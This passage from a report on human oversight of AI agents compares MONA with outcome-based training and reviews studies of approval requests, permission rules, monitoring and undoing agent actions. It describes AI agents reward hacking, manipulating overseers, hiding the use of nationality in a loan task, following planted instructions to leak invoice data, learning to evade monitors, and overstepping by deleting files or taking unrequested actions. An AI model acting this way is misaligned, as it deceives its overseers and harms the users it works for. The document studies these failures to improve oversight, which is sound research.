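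An overseer who cannot imagine the later paragraphs in that much detail is safe from them, but Ngo doubted that such an overseer could train a very capable agent. To approve the right bolt for a rocket months before launch, an overseer has to foresee the rest of the project in detail. An overseer who can do that could probably also foresee a manipulative text in enough detail to be manipulated by it.

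Lindner accepts that an agent with such a plan could score well under MONA, but thinks training is unlikely to produce one. Training changes an agent gradually, so a habit of preparing hacks would develop only if it earned more approval from the start. Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that MONA is guaranteed to prevent this. An agent might also pursue a long-term goal that its training never rewarded.

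Filan and Lindner narrowed the disagreement by considering how much the overseer foresees. If an AI sets up a company that will make high profits by fraud, an overseer who foresees neither the profits nor the fraud sees an odd action and has no reason to reward it. One who foresees both will reject it. The danger is an overseer who foresees the profits but not the fraud. Lindner thinks a person who imagines the future step by step will seldom be in this position, but he agrees that it could happen with a prediction market, because an overseer can learn from the market's price that profits will be high without learning why.

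Forecasting aids that predict a measured outcome more accurately help an overseer choose between honest proposals, but they can also make the overseer more likely to approve actions that will manipulate the measurement. A forecast that describes how the outcome will come about is safer, because the overseer can object to the means.

### Whether overseers should see outcomes

Liang and colleagues want overseers to see simulated outcomes because an AI can distort overseers' predictions. Farquhar and colleagues reply that showing outcomes restores the AI's incentive to manipulate those outcomes. They would keep foresight feedback and address single-step hacking in other ways, such as having AI assist the overseer.

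The two groups are worried about different failures, and each group's method leaves open the failure that the other's addresses. The false claim about the television was a single-step hack, so MONA would not have prevented it. Lindner says that RLHF as usually practised is already close to MONA, because it optimises a single response. If so, the shopping assistant trained on immediate ratings shows what can happen when overseers predict well-being from the AI's own description. In the loan task, the monitor did not object to the agent's summary, and scoring the outcome rewarded the agent's hidden use of nationality.

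An agent trained with MONA would also learn its overseer's honest mistakes, such as doctors' early trust in the heart drugs encainide and flecainide. Training on actual survival could have corrected that mistake, but only after patients had died.

The groups also differ in how much they trust a simulator. Liang and colleagues rely on its errors being independent of what the AI tells the user. Farquhar and colleagues' objection applies even to a simulator without errors, because a hack that produces a good-looking result in reality will produce the same result in an accurate simulation. In their ranking, a simulator that leaves out part of the world can be safer, because the agent gains nothing from hacks that depend on the missing part. Liang and colleagues' method is closest to the fourth row of the table above, except that a simulated customer, rather than the overseer, finishes the task.

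The loan experiment used an automatic score, so it does not show that people would be fooled in the same way. A person who sees the whole simulated sequence may notice something wrong. Filan imagines an AI that makes a mildly toxic chemical, which leaves the overseer woozy and inclined to approve. Lindner expects someone who sees this in a simulation to be more sceptical than someone who has already taken the chemical. This is an argument for showing overseers the simulated events instead of only the final result.

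The two groups also consider agents of different ability. Liang and colleagues tested small models that gave advice in short conversations, which left little opportunity to prepare a later hack. Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with agents that find strategies people cannot understand. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They also warned that using a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary RL can teach an agent to avoid detection.

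When an assistant's advice has a visible result soon afterwards, the evidence favours showing the overseer the outcome. Training on the overseer's predictions looks safer for an agent that can take many steps to influence what the overseer will later see, but so far the evidence for this comes only from toy and two-step tasks. When the outcome is years away, the choice matters less, because a simulated outcome is also a prediction. The overseer must then decide whose prediction to trust and whether it shows how the result comes about.

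One compromise is to show the overseer only the immediate result of each step. Shah recommends this for agents that use a computer, in a reply below *MONA*, a blog post in which Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain the method more plainly than in the paper with the same short title. If the task is to book a table, an overseer might carelessly approve a click on a restaurant's menu, but can reject it if they see the page that opens. This catches mistakes that show up immediately without rewarding anything that happens later, so it does not help with delayed effects.

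### Good plans that nobody understands

An agent that learns only what its overseer approves will miss good plans that the overseer cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

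Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example overstates the loss in performance. Lee took the move seriously when he returned to the board, and commentators began to see its point. Some of the openings that Go programs discovered are harder to appreciate, but they often make sense to a player who looks about ten moves ahead in a game of around 200. A strong player, or a group debating the move, might therefore approve many moves they would not have invented. Lindner makes the same point about research, where he often recognises good proposals he would not have thought of.

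However, people do not always recognise a good plan. In Moxnes's reindeer experiment, few participants removed the whole herd at first, even when an adviser correctly recommended it. An agent trained on the approval of participants who kept animals would have learned to keep too many. Ordinary RL with an accurate simulation of the lichen could have found the better plan, because the reward in that task matched what the owner wanted.

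Letting the agent explain its plan could reduce this loss. Farquhar and colleagues allow it, but warn that it makes single-step hacking more likely, since the agent can earn approval with a persuasive explanation. Overseers can also spend more effort on each judgement, for example by commissioning research, because training does not have to happen in real time. Lindner expects collecting approval to cost more than the simpler training might save.

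Filan proposes measuring the loss of ability under MONA by training a Go program on the approval of another program that plays about as well as a strong amateur. If the trained program became much stronger than its overseer, that would support Lindner's optimism. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so the experiment would measure this loss but not how much reward hacking MONA prevents.

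## Approving the actions of AI agents one at a time

A user asks an AI agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains planted instructions and follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send email, the user has approved the auditor, and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request gives the user a reason to refuse.

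Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, use this example to explain why approving every step is not the same as approving the result. Each step can be approved on its own because the agent has to read the raw rows to add them up, saving a file sends nothing to anyone, and the auditor is an approved recipient. But the user's restriction applies to the whole route from the rows to the auditor, so an overseer can see the violation only by connecting the last step with earlier ones. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, as distinct from a local violation, which is visible in the request itself, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient.

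### What the request shows

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval request helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned each to one of four displays. Each volunteer approved or denied 12 actions, half of which broke the user's restrictions, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the display showed | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
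|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details as well, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around a stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

In the invoice case, the stated consequence included the sentence "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The display did not compare this with the restriction, so that was left to the overseer.

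Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which lowered the unsafe approval rate by 22.5 percentage points. Arranging the same information around the consequence lowered it by another 8.3 points, or 7.9 after adjustment for differences such as the type of task. The 95% interval for the adjusted figure runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the arrangement may have made no difference. The arrangement made no difference when the violation depended on several linked steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each display, perhaps because one sentence cannot convey a chain that passes through several files.

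The fuller displays also made people reject more harmless requests, and this drawback grows when violations are rare. Suppose that 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. Replacing the plainest display with the fullest would prevent about 3 unsafe approvals and add about 58 mistaken rejections. That is worthwhile if an unsafe approval leaks a company's records and a mistaken rejection wastes a minute. In practice, people who rarely see a violation would probably pay less attention.

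The stated consequences were records of what had already happened, and nobody had to forecast anything. When the agent writes a file, the software behind the display gives the new file all the sources of the files that went into it. If *L*(*z*) is the set of sources behind file *z*, a file *z*′ written from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ gets at least

*L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ).

A file that really contains only totals is also derived from the raw rows, so the overseer still needs to see what the agent did with them. This method can reveal that raw data is about to leave the system, but not what will happen afterwards. For example, a complete log of the trapping on Macquarie Island would not have shown that rabbits would later increase.

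### Faster review and misplaced confidence

An overseer can also review the record of a finished task. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people do this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. They first watched 12 people use the ordinary record of steps and screenshots. On a task comparing the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

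They then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Another 12 people each judged eight finished answers, four with the ordinary record and four with the new display. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary record and 37 of 48 with the new display. When they spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display that the answer was right, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

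With so few people, the time saved could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is only just distinguishable from chance. The display plausibly raised confidence because it put a green tick next to each requirement the agent judged it had met, even when the agent was wrong. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and explanations of medical advice can also make wrong advice look reasonable.

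Live supervision has had more success. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise a web agent on sites designed to manipulate visitors, for instance with pre-ticked boxes. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising the agent. They often stopped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, which protected them even from tricks they had not noticed. But they noticed fewer tricks than when they used the sites themselves, because they watched what the agent was doing and ignored the rest of the page.

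### Rules written in advance

A user can write rules beforehand instead of answering every request. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with two alternatives. 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions, went beyond those tasks.

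One group decided whether to allow each action. In a second group, an AI reviewer approved some actions and passed the rest to the user, including all seven unrequested actions. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Decided every action | AI reviewer first | Own rules |
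|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who set their own rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than people who decided on every action (95% interval 8 to 32). Few of these actions went ahead because of the rules themselves. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision to the person each time, and people personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan did not ask people why they approved them. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The people with rules felt no less in control than the other groups.

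All 31 rule-writers agreed when the assistant asked whether to phone the airport to confirm the flight, but they may have wanted the call even though they hadn't requested it. People also approved 24 of 56 actions that, before the simulated day began, they had said the assistant should never take. These approvals are better evidence that people's answers in the moment can differ from what they want when they think about it beforehand.

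### How carefully people read requests

Programmers already often answer requests to approve an AI agent's actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests and let them give more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

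According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of requests to carry out single actions. Most of these actions are harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

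The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check. Still, the decline within a session fits what the practitioners said about themselves. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, though plans may also need changing more often than single commands do.

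### Blame when the result comes late

An overseer can learn from a bad result to approve better actions only if they can tell which approval was at fault. Researchers in reinforcement learning use the term "credit assignment" for working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later reward. If one bad step ruins a run of 20 approved steps and the overseer becomes warier of all 20, the added caution is misplaced for the other 19.

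In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this problem with 26 people who played six naval battle games, each up to seven minutes long. Every minute, players decided how many of their five aircraft to send to defend their own carrier and how many to attack the enemy's. One AI adviser gave advice on defence and another on attack. Players saw a final score after each game.

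The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser recommended sending them immediately and together. A player who kept losing therefore needed to overrule that adviser. But after a bad game, many players who had attacked early delayed their next attack, which had comparatively little effect on the score, and kept the same defence. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players often blamed the wrong decision, and so the wrong adviser.

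The researchers inferred this blame from what players changed. Delaying an attack to keep aircraft in reserve is a sensible idea, even if it didn't help much in this game. The screen also showed running scores, and no group received faster feedback for comparison, so the study does not establish that delay caused the mistake. In the reindeer task, people had only one decision a year to blame for a slow decline, whereas these players also had to work out which of several decisions was to blame.

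Six games were too few to find the cause by trial and error. By the usual standards of a clinical trial, it takes nearly 100 games with each of two options to detect that one raises the chance of winning from 40% to 60%. An overseer who waits months for each result will not get that many attempts.

An AI system that learns from approvals can learn these mistakes too. Under MONA, the overseer assigns credit by judging each step as it happens, so the agent learns any wrong lesson the overseer has drawn from earlier results. If the overseer reasoned like the players in the naval game, the agent would learn to attack later and keep its poor defence.

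Records of past approvals are hard to interpret. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue and advise designers not to treat it as a stable preference. They also recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach, which would give a system that learns from rejections better information about what was wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having overseers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. If overseers also record the result they expect, they can later check which prediction failed. Where a simulation exists, a developer can get better evidence by rerunning the task with one step changed, as Canale and Soulis did with failed office tasks.

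### Undoing mistakes

An overseer can tolerate missing more mistakes if someone can reverse them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully restoring an earlier state. Someone must have a complete record of that state, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Sending the invoice rows to the auditor fails the last condition, so it can't be fully undone even with a backup.

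Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes and put 115 of them, or 21.5%, in the least reversible one. These ratings are provisional. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI suggestions, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a less reversible class. Undoing an action can also cause harm. In their experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that someone else had made after the copy was saved. Undoing a mistake may destroy more later work the longer it goes unnoticed.

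For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss. Most users noticed the harm at once, but 10% noticed later and 8% never did. People are more likely to post about disasters than about small mishaps, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

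Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. A user who approves a command before it runs has to predict which files it will change. With this system, the user sees the changed files before deciding, so feedback on file changes relies on hindsight instead of foresight. Agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using the system succeeded as often as they did without it and interrupted the user less.

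This works only for effects that stay inside the file system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to reverse an agent's decisions or their side effects. Even fewer offered a way to reverse external effects such as payments. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, so the user does not have to answer every request.

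### Starting small and monitoring

If an action is irreversible, an overseer can first approve it for a few people or cases. Anthropic released the automated check for Claude Code this way. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview for one type of subscription in March and a release to all users in July. In August the company made the check the default for several subscriptions but left it optional for large organisations.

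A small first stage can reveal common, quick harms while they affect few people, but it is much less useful for rare ones. If an action harms 1 user in 1,000, a trial with 100 users has only a 10% chance of producing at least one case, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 users. The stage also has to last longer than the feedback delay, which was only weeks for the birds poisoned on Macquarie Island.

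Automated monitoring can catch some of what tired overseers miss. Hossain and colleagues let their tracking software block actions and tested it on two small AI agents facing planted instructions. Without the software, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs. With it, they did so in 6 and 7, but each agent completed 4 fewer of 120 harmless tasks. The software detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations when it had records of every event and 51 when some were missing.

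Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. An earlier version did slightly worse on real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, missing 17% of 52 such actions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. When it missed one, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" of a program may not want it to delete the copies that colleagues share. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

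Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors among the approval requests to see whether overseers catch them. Overseers can then get immediate feedback, even if the effects of real approvals take years to appear. But somebody has to recognise an error before planting it, so this tests whether overseers are paying attention, not whether they can foresee an effect that nobody has thought of.
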